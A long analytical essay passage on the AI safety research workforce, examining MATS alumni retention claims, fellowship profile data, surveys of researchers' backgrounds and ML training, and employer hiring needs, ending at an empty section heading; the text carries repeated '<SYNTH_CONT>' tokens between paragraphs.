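According to his public biography, Kidd, the head of MATS, organised an effective altruism group at the University of Queensland from 2018 to 2021. He studied there for a doctorate in physics from 2017 to 2023, and has led or co-led MATS since 2022. His time in the field starts in 2018 if student organising counts, or in 2022 if only a job at a safety organisation does. A count of alignment researchers might leave him out because he runs a training programme.

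A research manager at MATS spent seven years as a data analyst for the Seattle Mariners baseball team and moved into AI safety in 2025 after taking part in two safety programmes. This person seems to have switched to alignment from another career, but only if managing researchers counts as alignment work.

Studies of millions of profiles have to replace such judgements with rules. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched the job titles and descriptions in about 535 million employment records for AI-related words. They labelled each job rather than each worker, so a person could move into or out of AI during a career. A study of tenure in safety would also need to label individual jobs, but this one had no safety category and its networks stop in 2022. Keywords would also work badly for safety, because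 a search for the word would return factory inspectors and miss alignment researchers with generic titles.

Another rule classifies jobs by employer. *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?* (2025) treats every job at a company on its list, which includes Anthropic and OpenAI, as generative-AI work, so an accountant at Anthropic counts. A similar rule for safety would mislabel most employees of the big AI companies, where safety staff were about 3% of the workforce in Olson's count.

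Judging skill from profiles is harder still. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) gave a central estimate of 1,121 highly technical ML researchers among the 3.27 million employees at 403 consulting organisations, with an 80% interval of 252 to 3,165. According to the study, résumés are a noisy signal of competence, and LinkedIn may cover companies in some regions poorly.

### Clay's 647 profiles

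*Where do AI safety fellows go?* analyses the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine fellowships. Christopher Clay chose fellowships that he thought could lead directly to a job. About a third of the fellows come from MATS. Some of the other fellowships, such as GovAI and Talos, prepare people for governance work, so the dataset is better evidence about AI safety as a whole than about alignment research.

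Clay checked whether each person had done another fellowship before or after the one that put them in the dataset. These are the results for the whole dataset and the five largest groups:

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did an earlier fellowship | Did a later fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
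| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |

The nine groups add up to 665, so some people probably appear under two fellowships. Of the 139 people who had done at least one other fellowship, 80 had done one before and 72 had done one after, so 13 must have done both.

Clay was surprised that so few had done an earlier fellowship, and he concluded that these programmes mostly take people from outside the usual sequence of fellowships. But some of the other 87.6% will have already worked on safety in a university group or on their own, and others will have left a junior programme off their profile, as Clay warns. The figure for later fellowships is probably also too low, because the dataset includes current participants, who have had no chance to do another.

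A second fellowship isn't a sign of long experience, because someone halfway through it may have been in the field for less than a year. One reader suggested thinking of a fellowship as mentoring plus money for a career change, which takes some people three months and others six.

The estimate that 80% of alumni still work in AI safety was a quick by-product of this project. Clay extracted the data partly with AI tools, then judged whether each person worked in safety. When two readers said they were surprised by how high the share was, he replied that he had used no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He also estimated that about 30 fellows, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside their explicit safety teams. If the 80% excludes these people, counting them would raise it to about 85%.

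Including current participants may also have raised the share, though probably not by much. If 60 of the 647 were still on a fellowship and Clay counted them all as working in safety, the share among the other 587 would be 78%.

A more serious problem is that the dataset includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. A former fellow who now works on safety has more reason to list it than one who went into banking. MATS reports having had 446 fellows in its first four years, and Clay's 218 profiles cover 49% of them. If he collected the profiles before the 98 fellows of summer 2025 had updated their pages, they cover 63% of the other 348.

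### How MATS arrives at 80%

MATS also says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety, but its statements differ on which alumni the figure covers. Its call for applications for summer 2026, as sent to an academic mailing list, gave the figure for alumni who graduated before 2025. The version MATS posted on the EA Forum referred simply to "alumni". In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview, Kidd said that 80% of all 446 fellows had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety.

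The difference is dozens of people. If 98 of the 446 took part in summer 2025, at most 348 graduated before 2025. 80% of those earlier graduates is at most 278 people, while 80% of all 446 is 357.

The broadest version, which applies the 80% to all 446 people, is also hard to believe. According to MATS, 75 of the 98 were staying on for a six-month extension, and many of them would still have been on it at the time of the interview. Unless MATS counted the extension as a permanent job, 96% of the other 371 would have needed one to bring the total to 357. MATS's call for autumn 2026 applies the 80% only to people who graduated before 2025, which is more credible.

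Even that claim uses a broad definition of safety work. Kidd said in the interview that the 80% includes independent researchers living on grants. The figure also covers security work, and it counts researchers together with people who manage or train them, such as Kidd, who took part in the pilot programme before he joined the staff.

MATS first reported that 7% of respondents to its 2024 alumni survey were working on AI capabilities, meaning making AI systems more powerful, but the corrected figure was 1%, or one person out of 72. Kidd explained in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies* that the original figure included two people who had finished the programme too late to fall within the report's scope and two who had replied after the cut-off for the published data. Including the late replies would have given three out of 74, or 4%. Some members of safety teams at AI companies had also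 ticked both alignment and capabilities, so the two categories overlapped.

Kidd added that the survey data were incomplete and that MATS was separately researching where each alumnus had ended up, since this was usually public. The 80% figure probably comes from that work, although the calls for applications don't explain how it was calculated. Tracing alumni individually is better than relying on a survey, because former fellows who don't respond may still be listed on an employer's website.

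Clay was somewhat reassured that his result matched MATS's. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because a third of his profiles are from MATS and both analyses probably relied on many of the same public pages. Neither analysis gives retention one, two or three years after a fellowship. A single figure for all alumni combines people who left their programme a few months ago with people who left years ago and have had much longer to change career.

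A newer MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, adds little. It received 123 responses, about 28% of the programme's 446 fellows. In the resulting table, 83% to 100% of each cohort worked at an AI safety organisation, but the accompanying text gives a range of 50% to 80% or more. In an overview of the analysis, MATS (2026) advises readers to treat the survey as an upper bound because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond.

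### What the missing alumni could change

Even with no information about the people who didn't reply, it is possible to calculate the lowest and highest values that the true share could take. Suppose a share *r* of alumni reply, and a share *s* of those who reply work in safety. The lowest value assumes that none of the others do, and the highest assumes that they all do:

> lowest possible share = *r* × *s*
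>
> highest possible share = *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*)

The distance between the two is 1 − *r*, the share of people who didn't reply, whatever the respondents said.

MATS reported that 18 of the 36 fellows in its spring 2024 extension took part in a follow-up about five months after the extension ended. Eleven of the 18 (61%) worked full-time on AI safety, and another four (22%) did some safety-related work. The full-time share for all 36 fellows could be anywhere from 31% (11 fellows), if none of the other 18 worked full-time on AI safety, to 81% (29 fellows), if all of them did.

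The same method works for profiles if you replace survey respondents with the people an analyst found. The last two rows here depend on the assumptions that Clay's 80% holds for his MATS profiles and that everyone who answered the 2025 survey worked in safety.

| Data | People found | Whole group | Share in safety among those found | Possible share in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 extension, full-time safety work | 18 | 36 | 61% | 31–81% |
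| Spring 2024 extension, any safety work | 18 | 36 | 83% | 42–92% |
| Clay's MATS profiles | 218 | 446 | 80% | 39–90% |
| MATS survey of 2025 | 123 | 446 | 100% | 28–100% |

The true share is probably between the two extremes, since it is unlikely that all the alumni who didn't respond left the field or that all of them stayed. If the fellows from the 2024 extension who didn't respond were half as likely as those who did to work full-time on safety, the share for the whole group would be 46%. MATS thinks successful alumni are more likely to respond, which is a reason to expect the true share to be lower than the reported one.

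Tracing most of the alumni would narrow the range. If MATS had found 90% of its earlier graduates and 80% of those worked in safety, the true share would be between 72% and 82%, depending on how many of the untraced graduates also worked in safety. This range is only an illustration, because MATS hasn't published how many people it failed to find or how it counted them. But a figure close to 80% for graduates from before 2025 is plausible if the tracing was reasonably complete.

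The definition of safety work can affect the retention rate as much as the missing people do. Of the 18 fellows in the follow-up, six were doing independent research and four were studying for a doctorate. Only one to three worked for an established safety organisation, as different parts of MATS's write-up give different figures. The retention rate for these 18 people could be 83%, 61% or less than 20%, depending on the definition.

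Students would be especially hard to classify from LinkedIn, and 48% of the 63 fellows in the winter 2023–24 MATS programme were still studying for a degree.

### People who never took a fellowship

Even complete alumni records would describe only one way into the field. If at most 278 people from MATS's earlier cohorts work in AI safety, they make up no more than about a quarter of the roughly 1,100 technical and non-technical workers McAleese counted, and a much smaller share if the field has several thousand people. Other fellowships add to this number, but nobody has published a combined list without duplicates.

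These records also can't show how many of today's researchers were in the field before large language models. MATS is about five years old, so all its fellows took part after GPT-3's release in 2020. Some had worked on alignment earlier, but they would be a small and unusual sample of the people active then. Average tenure among MATS alumni would be short mainly because the programme is young.

Fellows also differ from typical recent entrants. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 programme, and MATS made offers to about 120 of them, or 5%. Among the types of reference applicants supplied, one from an AI safety organisation was the strongest predictor of selection. The programme therefore tends to admit people who already have a connection to the field, and they are probably more likely than other applicants to stay in it. The 80% retention rate among fellows is thus weak evidence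 of how many of the other applicants stay.

Kidd said in an interview with Cognitive Revolution that the fellows' median age is 27, and that about 20% had no bachelor's degree and about 15% had a doctorate. As in AE Studio's sample, most are therefore too young to have had an established career elsewhere.

The oldest participant in a recent cohort was between 55 and 60. Of the 90 fellows in summer 2024, 12 had completed a doctorate and 11 were working on one. Kidd gives a median age of 35 for the 12 oldest. A person of 35 could have had a substantial career elsewhere, so the programme does admit career changers, although they seem to be a minority.

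People with long careers need a fellowship less. An AI company can hire an experienced engineer directly or transfer one from another team, and that person never appears in any programme's records. The outcomes of the 2024 extension suggest that companies wanted this kind of experience. MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a leading AI company and then did, although one fellow took a technical job outside safety at such a company. Fellows worried that these employers wanted three to five years of software or ML engineering experience.

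That was a small group at one point in time, and MATS has since reported that more than 200 alumni work at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. But in January 2026 Kidd still described experienced people as scarce. He said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and that one person there had 18 direct reports. Teams growing that fast need recruits who can soon manage others. Hiring managers told MATS that they had the money to hire but that people who met their standard were extremely hard to find.

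If companies fill such posts with people from outside the fellowships, alumni records will make safety teams look younger and less experienced than they are. The size of this distortion is unknown, because there appears to be no profile-based study of safety staff as a whole. Olson's column reported how many safety staff Glass.ai had found but didn't cover their earlier careers.

An analyst with a list of those staff could look up each person's first job, first safety role and highest degree. This would cover senior hires as well as former fellows, but it would still miss people without a public profile. Clay has already done much of this work for fellows. He shares his dataset on request and suggests using it to study how retention changes over time and how academic background affects a person's path through the fellowships.

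## Prior fields, and telling converts from beginners

No published dataset shows both what alignment researchers did before and how long they have been in the field, so nobody can say what share of them are converts from other fields. Training programmes publish some information about their participants, most of whom are early in their careers. Many have already spent years in another field as doctoral students or software engineers, so it is hard to classify them as beginners or converts.

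### Three measures of prior field

A person's prior field could mean the field of their degree, of their last job before alignment, or of their earlier publications, and these often differ. For example, one member of MATS's staff has two degrees in mechanical engineering and worked as a senior software developer for 18 years before specialising in AI safety. This person's prior field is engineering if classified by degree and software if classified by last job. A publication search might well find nothing, since few software developers publish research.

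A research manager at MATS has a background in plasma physics, worked on fusion power and then did research on AI policy. Judged by degree, the manager's prior field is physics. Judged by the last job before AI safety, it is fusion if policy research counts as AI safety, and AI policy if only technical work counts. A research manager is not necessarily an alignment researcher, but researchers' careers can be just as hard to classify. Christiano was already working part-time on AI safety during his doctorate, so his time in his prior field overlapped with his time in AI safety.

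Degree subject is easy to collect but almost useless for separating converts from beginners, because a 22-year-old physics graduate and a professor with twenty years in the field would both be recorded as "physics". The last job is more helpful if the source also gives its length. Publications give both a subject and a date, but only for people who publish. All three can miss a move within ML. A computer-vision researcher who takes up alignment after ten years is a convert, but may have the same degree, employer and job title as before.

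### Years of AI research in a survey of experts

The most recent survey of working researchers covers education and experience but not prior field. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked 93 experts in AI safety and ethics for their views on research with human subjects. They mainly invited people who had attended the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and had some research record, such as one published paper or a senior post. They recruited others through social media and by searching Google Scholar for people who had written influential papers, and did not pay participants.

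Of the 93 respondents, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 worked in areas such as psychology and human–computer interaction, 25 in governance and 10 in philosophy or ethics. The technical category includes model training and evaluation as well as alignment, so the number of alignment researchers may be well below 32. Sixty-six respondents worked or studied at universities and only seven worked in industry, so the sample provides little information about safety teams at AI companies. Forty-one had a doctorate and another 22 were studying for one.

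| Years of AI research | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 31 | 33% |
| 3–5 | 32 | 34% |
| 6–9 | 24 | 26% |
| 10 or more | 6 | 6% |

The median is four years and the mean is 4.4. The mean is slightly too low, because it treats everyone with ten or more years as having exactly ten.

Bo and colleagues label these figures as experience in AI safety and ethics, but they asked respondents for years of research on "AI or AI-related topics". The professor with twenty years in ML and one in alignment would have answered "10+". A philosopher who had worked on ethics for twenty years and on AI for two would have answered "2". The survey overstates time in the field for people who came from ML and omits the earlier careers of people who came from elsewhere. Comparing its median with AE Studio's, which was under two years, would not show that the field had become more experienced.

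### Backgrounds of programme participants

Data from training programmes cover people preparing to enter the field, some of whom will never work in it. ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches ML skills for AI safety, gives some of the most detailed figures. The two groups in this table can overlap, since a doctoral student may have worked as an engineer.

| ARENA cohort | Participants | Held or were studying for a doctorate | A year or more as a software engineer |
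|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0, 2025 | 27 | 7 (26%) | 6 (22%) |
| 7.0, January–February 2026 | 29 | 7 (24%) | 7 (24%) |
| 8.0, May–June 2026 | 26 | 12 (46%) | 4 (15%) |

The share of participants who had or were studying for a doctorate nearly doubled between two cohorts that started less than five months apart, so a single cohort is a poor guide to who takes the course, let alone who enters the field.

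When they joined, eight members of the summer 2026 cohort were doctoral students and another eight worked in AI safety or had come from a safety fellowship. Two were undergraduates or master's students, one was a software engineer, one worked in cybersecurity, and ARENA put the other six under "other". Four members had worked as software engineers for more than a year, so at least three of them were counted in a different category. Recording only people's current occupations can miss earlier careers in this way. ARENA mentions epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics among the cohort's fields but doesn't say how many people came from each.

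The winter cohort shows how loosely programmes use terms for career stage. ARENA reports that a large proportion were mid-career software engineers hoping to move into AI safety, but it counted anyone with at least a year in the job. The vast majority of participants were between their mid-twenties and early thirties. With an eight-year cut-off for converts, a 31-year-old who started work at 22 could qualify, but a 26-year-old could not. The published figures don't show how many of the seven engineers met that cut-off.

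Who takes the course also depends on how ARENA recruits. It advertises through channels such as the 80,000 Hours job board, tests applicants' coding, and looks for people who already have some involvement in AI safety. Many programmers are therefore to be expected among its participants. ARENA says an earlier cohort also included people from medical technology and management consulting, but again gives no numbers.

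Other programmes publish less about their participants' backgrounds. SPAR (2025), which pairs people with mentors for online research projects, had more than 160 participants in spring 2025, many of them early in their careers. SPAR said of its spring 2026 round that mentors often look for a background in subjects such as ML, biology, physics or law, and that many participants have no research experience. MATS wrote in its call for applications that many successful fellows come from mathematics, physics, policy research or security studies. These descriptions show that the programmes accept people from a wide range of fields, but not what share come from each, because "many" could mean a tenth of participants or most of them.

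Admissions policies can shift the mix of converts and beginners in either direction. BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* reports that the course's selection slightly favoured professionals over high-school students. After checking what a few rejected applicants had gone on to do, the organisers thought they should probably have accepted those applicants.

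### Backgrounds of applicants

Applicants are a larger and less selected group than participants, and are further from being researchers. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives applicants' level of education for five cohorts up to summer 2026, but not what they studied.

| MATS cohort | Completed applications | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 1,184 | 44% | 32% | 20% |
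| 7.0 | 878 | 38% | 34% | 24% |
| 8.0 | 1,454 | 36% | 33% | 27% |
| 9.0 | 1,296 | 35% | 36% | 28% |
| 10.0, summer 2026 | 2,210 | 35% | 32% | 8% |

MATS's table of applicants' qualifications contradicts its written summary, which describes a slow trend towards fewer formal qualifications and a growing share with bachelor's degrees. In the table, the bachelor's share fell from 44% to 35%, and the doctoral share rose in every cohort until summer 2026, when it dropped to 8%. The figures for that cohort add up to only 75%, apparently because the table leaves out people with no recorded level of education. If all of them had doctorates, the doctoral share would be 33%, so the drop may come entirely from missing data.

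Some people apply more than once. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, or 26%, had applied before. The five cohorts together drew about 7,000 applications from considerably fewer people, some of whom have been trying to get in for years.

The way MATS scored these applicants also made it harder for people from distant fields to become fellows. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, research skills made up half the score for the programme's empirical track. MATS multiplied an applicant's research mark by 1 if their experience was directly relevant to the projects they had applied for, by 0.85 if it was adjacent, and by 0.6 if it was distant. Someone with full marks for everything would therefore have scored 100% with direct experience and 80% with distant experience. This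 may be a sensible way to choose people for a short fellowship, but it means the backgrounds of fellows can't be taken to represent those of everyone who wants to join the field.

### Experienced people trying to enter

In 2026, interviewers spoke to 18 experienced professionals who were making a serious effort to move into AI safety, and to seven leaders and recruiters who already worked in it. The professionals averaged 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, law, government and health care, and a few had more than 30. At least three had given up stable, well-paid jobs to try. Most reported spending hundreds of hours on applications, courses and other preparation. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

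Seven of the 18 felt at some point that they couldn't keep going. Five had started building their own projects or organisations instead, and three more were considering it. Three had won grants for career changes or places on paid fellowships.

Several professionals thought these difficulties arose because employers couldn't judge experience from outside the field. Some of the people who did the hiring partly agreed. Five of them described screening questions that tested familiarity with the community, such as which events or programmes a candidate had attended, and someone with fifteen years in another profession has had little reason to attend any. But one organisation had found that candidates with impressive CVs in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials. Another had 670 applicants for one position, and being turned down amid that much competition doesn't show that an employer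 undervalued a candidate's earlier career.

These interviews can't be used to estimate how many mid-career people are trying to enter the field or how many succeed. Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article about hiring in AI safety, which probably attracted people with complaints about hiring. The interviewers didn't separate those who had found work from those still looking, and many wanted jobs in operations, policy or communications rather than alignment research. The interviews do show that an experienced person can spend a long time on the edge of the field without appearing on any organisation's staff list.

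Programme records can miss such people too. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* argues that full-time overseas fellowships shut out many skilled engineers and researchers. TARA, a 14-week part-time programme, is meant for those who can't pause their work or studies or leave their families for months. People with established careers are more likely to face these limits than recent graduates, so figures from full-time programmes probably understate how many experienced people want to move into the field.

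### Linking background to time in the field

To tell converts from beginners, an analyst needs to know how long each person has been in the field and what they did before. Separate totals are not enough. If *A* of *N* people are new to a field and *B* of them have had a long career, the number who are both can be anywhere between two limits:

> fewest possible = *A* + *B* − *N*, or zero if this is negative
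>
> most possible = the smaller of *A* and *B*

In the survey by Bo and colleagues, 31 of the 93 respondents had done AI research for two years or less, and 41 had completed a doctorate. The published totals don't show how many respondents were in both groups, so anywhere from none to all of the 31 newcomers to AI research could have had a doctorate.

Bo and colleagues give individual details for the 17 experts they interviewed. Six had one or two years of experience in AI research. Five of them were students, and the sixth held a research post at a university. This suggests that people new to AI research are mostly early in their careers, but six people are far too few to show this, and a student may have had another career first.

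Some studies exclude newcomers by design. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts, each required to have either two years in a relevant role or three substantial research contributions. The panel therefore can't be used to measure the share of beginners.

The sources that come closest to linking the two are these:

| Source | People | Time in the field | Prior field | Length of earlier career |
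|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues | 93 researchers | No, only years of AI research | No | Partly, from education |
| AE Studio | 124 researchers | Yes | No | Partly, from age |
| Clay | 647 fellows | Job dates on profiles | On profiles, unpublished | Job dates on profiles |
| ARENA, summer 2026 | 26 participants | Only whether they already worked in AI safety | Occupation, and a few fields without counts | Partly, from degree level |
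| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,203 applicants | Yes, for 56% | On applications, unpublished | On applications, unpublished |

MATS's application records are the most promising source for telling converts from beginners, because MATS asked applicants about their background and how long they had been engaged with AI safety. So far, it has published only how well length of engagement predicts whether a research group ranked an applicant for a place, not a table of engagement by prior field. In a random pair of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked applicant would have reported the longer engagement about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

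Such a table would also have gaps, because applicants described their engagement in their own words and MATS's software could interpret only 1,235 people's answers. It discarded answers over 80 characters, and people with complicated histories, such as two years of occasional reading followed by a part-time project, are the most likely to have written long answers. Others may have left the question blank because they had nothing to report. If so, the usable answers would overstate how long applicants had been involved.

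MATS has also matched application records to the later jobs of 106 alumni who answered its 2025 survey. It could use these data to check whether people from different fields ended up in different work, but its published results group the alumni by cohort, not background.

AE Studio's survey could help tell converts from beginners among working researchers. It asked about age and time in the field, and the company has released the anonymised answers. If the released data include ages, anyone could count the respondents who were over 35 and had been in alignment for less than two years. Most of them would probably be converts, but the count would also include people who had previously been studying or raising children, and it would not show which fields the converts came from.

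### Are most entrants beginners?

There is good evidence that most people who enter through programmes are young. The median MATS fellow is 27, and nearly everyone in ARENA's winter cohort was in their early thirties or younger. Respondents to AE Studio's survey, who already worked in the field, were also mostly under 30. SPAR takes many people with no research experience.

But young entrants aren't necessarily beginners. Only six people in ARENA's winter cohort and two in its summer cohort were full-time students below doctoral level, and many of the others had several years of research or engineering experience. A fourth-year doctoral student in particle physics who moves into alignment has changed field and knows how to do research, but hasn't had an established career. An eight-year cut-off puts that student in the same category as a new graduate, whether or not the doctorate counts as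 work, even though the two have very different skills. The programmes' figures are therefore much better evidence that most of their entrants are early in their careers than that most are new to research.

The programmes' records also leave out people who enter the field without them. A company can recruit an engineer like Irpan straight from another research team, and a professor can start writing alignment papers without applying to a programme. Both routes favour people with established careers. If these routes bring in as many people as the fellowships do, converts could be common in the field even if they are rare in every programme's records.

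Even if converts are a small minority, they may matter out of proportion to their number. Suppose 10 of 100 newcomers have each worked elsewhere for 15 years and the other 90 for two years. The ten converts then have 45% of the group's combined experience (150 years out of 330). Senior people also affect what others can work on, since a professor who takes up alignment can supervise students who want to study it. Companies need managers as well, which is why Kidd describes experienced people as scarce.

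All of this depends on how well experience transfers. An ML engineer can probably start contributing to alignment research quickly, but the value of fifteen years in an unrelated field is less clear. The central position of authors who changed institution mid-career doesn't help answer this, because most of them seem to have worked on safety both before and after the move.

Data from MATS give some reason for caution about judging people by their past. In three cohorts, the information in fellows' applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, and prior career can account for only part of that. The result covers only people MATS had already selected, so it doesn't show that background is irrelevant among applicants in general. Mentors were also rating work on a short fellowship. A convert's main advantage might appear years later, when they lead a team or train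 students, and nobody has compared converts with beginners over that length of time.

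## How much machine-learning training researchers have

Nobody appears to have published figures on the ML training of alignment researchers as a group. The closest figure is from Anthropic, where about half of the technical staff had no ML experience before they joined, but most of those people probably don't work on safety. The other evidence is data on a few small groups, surveys that record only people's highest degree, and employers' accounts of what they want from recruits.

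### Four kinds of training

"ML training" can mean a degree in the subject, papers at ML conferences, engineering experience, or a short course taken to enter alignment. A person can have any one of these without the other three.

| Kind of training | Someone who has only this kind | Where it might appear |
|---|---|---|
| Degree in ML | A new graduate with a master's in ML who has done only coursework | CVs, and surveys that ask for degree subject |
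| Papers at ML conferences | A statistician who proved one theorem for a colleague's NeurIPS paper | Publication databases |
| Engineering experience | A self-taught programmer who has kept a retailer's recommendation models running for four years | Job histories, if the titles are specific enough |
| Short course | A particle physicist who has just finished five weeks at ARENA | Programme records, and profiles that mention the course |

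All four could truthfully report ML training on a survey, but they would struggle with different parts of an alignment job. The graduate may never have worked in a large codebase, and the statistician may never have trained a model.

A doctorate in physics or mathematics doesn't belong in the table because the name of the degree doesn't show whether its holder learned ML. Some physicists do, for instance by training a neural network to sort collision data. When Anthropic was still small, one of its employees looked up the backgrounds of 24 technical staff. Twelve had doctorates, of which nine were in physics, two in philosophy and one in biology. None was in ML, though the company hired two people with ML doctorates soon afterwards. A survey of highest degree level alone would have shown that half the group had doctorates, but not that none of those doctorates was in ML.

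The two ARENA cohorts of 2026 also show that a doctorate is a poor indicator of ML skills. Participants rated themselves out of ten before and after the course, including on PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks.

| | Winter cohort | Summer cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Held or were studying for a doctorate | 24% | 46% |
| Neural-network basics, before the course | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| PyTorch, before the course | 4.9 | 4.3 |
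| PyTorch, after the course | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| Skipped the optional introductory week | 6 of 29 | 2 of 27 |
| Average estimate of time needed to learn that week's material alone | 1.6 weeks | 2.6 weeks |

The summer cohort had almost twice the share of doctorates but rated itself lower on ML. It also had fewer software engineers, which may explain some of the difference. ARENA suggests that the cohort also rated itself low in more specialised topics because doctoral students from other fields were especially aware of what they didn't know. Some participants later decided that they had underrated themselves. Attendance at the introductory week, which doesn't depend on a rating scale, also suggests that the summer cohort knew less ML, but attendance partly reflects confidence, and the numbers are small.

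Self-ratings are also a poor way to compare a short course with other training. A participant who rates their PyTorch skill seven out of ten on the last day of a course has a different kind of knowledge from an engineer who would give the same rating after five years in a job.

### ML experience among people already in the field

The figure for Anthropic's staff comes from its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, which also gives the share with doctorates as about half. These two halves of the staff could overlap completely or not at all, so the share of technical staff with a doctorate and no earlier ML experience could be anywhere from zero to 50%. We can't work out the share from the early count of 24 people, because a physicist may have worked in ML between finishing a doctorate and joining Anthropic.

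The company doesn't define ML experience, so it's unclear whether a single university course counts. It also has a reason to stress how many people came without any, because the page is meant to encourage applications. An earlier version, Anthropic's *Join the team*, gave the same encouragement but added that some roles require ML experience. If safety research is one of those, alignment researchers at Anthropic could have much more ML training than their colleagues. Olson's column put the company's safety staff at 119, a small enough group that they could differ greatly from the company average without changing it much.

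There is a little evidence that at least one team doing safety research resembled the rest of the company. Anthropic's interpretability team once told potential applicants that most of its members had worked in other fields, and listed physics, mathematics, biology, neuroscience, data visualisation and software engineering. The team still wanted applicants to have some practical experience with interpretability, such as having replicated a published result. People can gain that experience at home, without any of the four kinds of training in the table.

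People can also get ML training after they enter the field. In ARENA's summer cohort, eight members were already in the field in some form, and six had accepted full-time jobs in AI safety or alignment before the course began. ARENA doesn't give separate marks for these people or describe their jobs, some of which may not have been technical. Still, surveys taken in May and July could have put the same researcher in different categories.

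Most other sources record only people's level of education. Bo and colleagues offered respondents five options, from a bachelor's degree to a completed doctorate, and didn't ask what subject they had studied. They did ask for people's current discipline, but someone who now works on model evaluation may have trained in any field. MATS reported that 10% of its 63 fellows in winter 2023–24 had a doctorate and that 17% had a master's degree as their highest qualification. Neither these figures nor those for MATS applicants include the subject.

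Publication records could fill part of the gap, but only if an analyst traced each author's earlier papers.

MATS has a more detailed measure for people who applied to do experimental work in summer 2026. A language model graded their applications separately for ML engineering, software engineering and mathematics, according to MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*. These grades made up 50%, 30% and 20% of a technical score, which counted for 35% of the total. ML engineering therefore made up 17.5% of an applicant's total score, compared with 50% for research skills.

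MATS hasn't published the distribution of applicants' marks for ML engineering, so it's unclear how many had much experience of it. Earlier cohorts, whose members are more likely to be working in the field by now, have no comparable marks, and MATS notes that it would have to regrade their CVs to produce them.

### What employers want

Employers' needs have been described in more detail than the workforce itself. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues conducted 31 anonymous interviews for MATS with senior researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and others. They divided researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from each one. Connectors develop new ideas that link theory to experiments. Amplifiers are technically competent, but their main strength is managing or communicating.

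Safety teams at the large AI companies most wanted experienced Iterators with a strong ML background. Nearly every role there also required excellent software skills, because a weak programmer would get lost in the company's code. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted Iterators, then ML engineers, but would accept less experience. Those with 10 to 30 staff had a greater need for Amplifiers. Academics also mostly wanted Iterators, but valued Connectors more than other employers did and favoured work that related today's language models to older AI research.

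A member of Anthropic's interpretability team disagreed with this account of the companies. The team's most important vacancy was for a manager. The employee also thought the report undervalued research engineers, without whom one of the team's best-known papers would have been impossible. One of the interviewers replied that research engineers were much like Iterators, and that a single manager allows for five to ten more of them. Both agreed that the work needed strong engineering.

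yams and colleagues also made a claim about people already in the field, which is that Iterators had almost always proved themselves elsewhere first, often as productive engineers in industry or academia. They gave no numbers and didn't say how many had worked in ML. They thought that hiring Iterators from outside AI safety could mean six months or more of extra training, which suggests that general technical ability was often not enough.

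The same report recommended a timed coding test for spotting strong Iterators. MATS later compared fellows' scores on that test with their mentors' ratings in three cohorts and found almost no relationship. This suggests that, above a certain level, more programming skill did little for a fellow's research. It doesn't show that programming skill is unimportant, because applicants with high scores were more likely to get in and most people with low scores never became fellows.

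MATS repeated the exercise with 23 interviews in late 2025 and found that organisations still wanted people with deeper ML training. They also had trouble finding people who could work in large codebases, coordinate with other teams and judge which research was worth doing. Interviewees expected AI tools to reduce the need for junior staff who mainly carry out other people's plans. Experienced engineers got more from these tools because they could tell when the generated code was badly designed.

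A survey of 38 leaders of AI safety organisations, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), puts less weight on technical training. Except for technical research, several respondents considered a BlueDot course or a fellowship enough preparation in AI for talented people, or for those with one to three years of relevant experience. Respondents found it hardest to recruit chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. Barnes wrote the piece as advice for job hunters and doesn't say how many leaders gave each answer.

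Job advertisements provide larger numbers but less detail. From March 2023 to March 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security, each tagged with the main skills required. The research tag appeared on 43% of them, policy on 24.4%, software engineering on 20.7% and information security on 18.7%. The mix depended heavily on the employer:

| Employer | Postings | Research | Research and software engineering |
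|---|---|---|---|
| Six AI companies | 645 | 37% | 17% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | 54% | 21% |
| Universities | 229 | 86% | 10% |
| 53 nonprofits | 440 | 47% | 10% |
| All postings | 3,654 | 43% | 10% |

None of the board's 12 tags is for ML. A job training models would probably be tagged as research, software engineering or both, but so would many jobs that involve no ML. Of the 1,571 research postings, 414 also had the policy tag, and some of those jobs must have involved studying laws or institutions rather than models. The 43% therefore doesn't measure the share of jobs that required ML training, let alone the share of researchers who have it.

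### Why demand is a poor guide to the workforce

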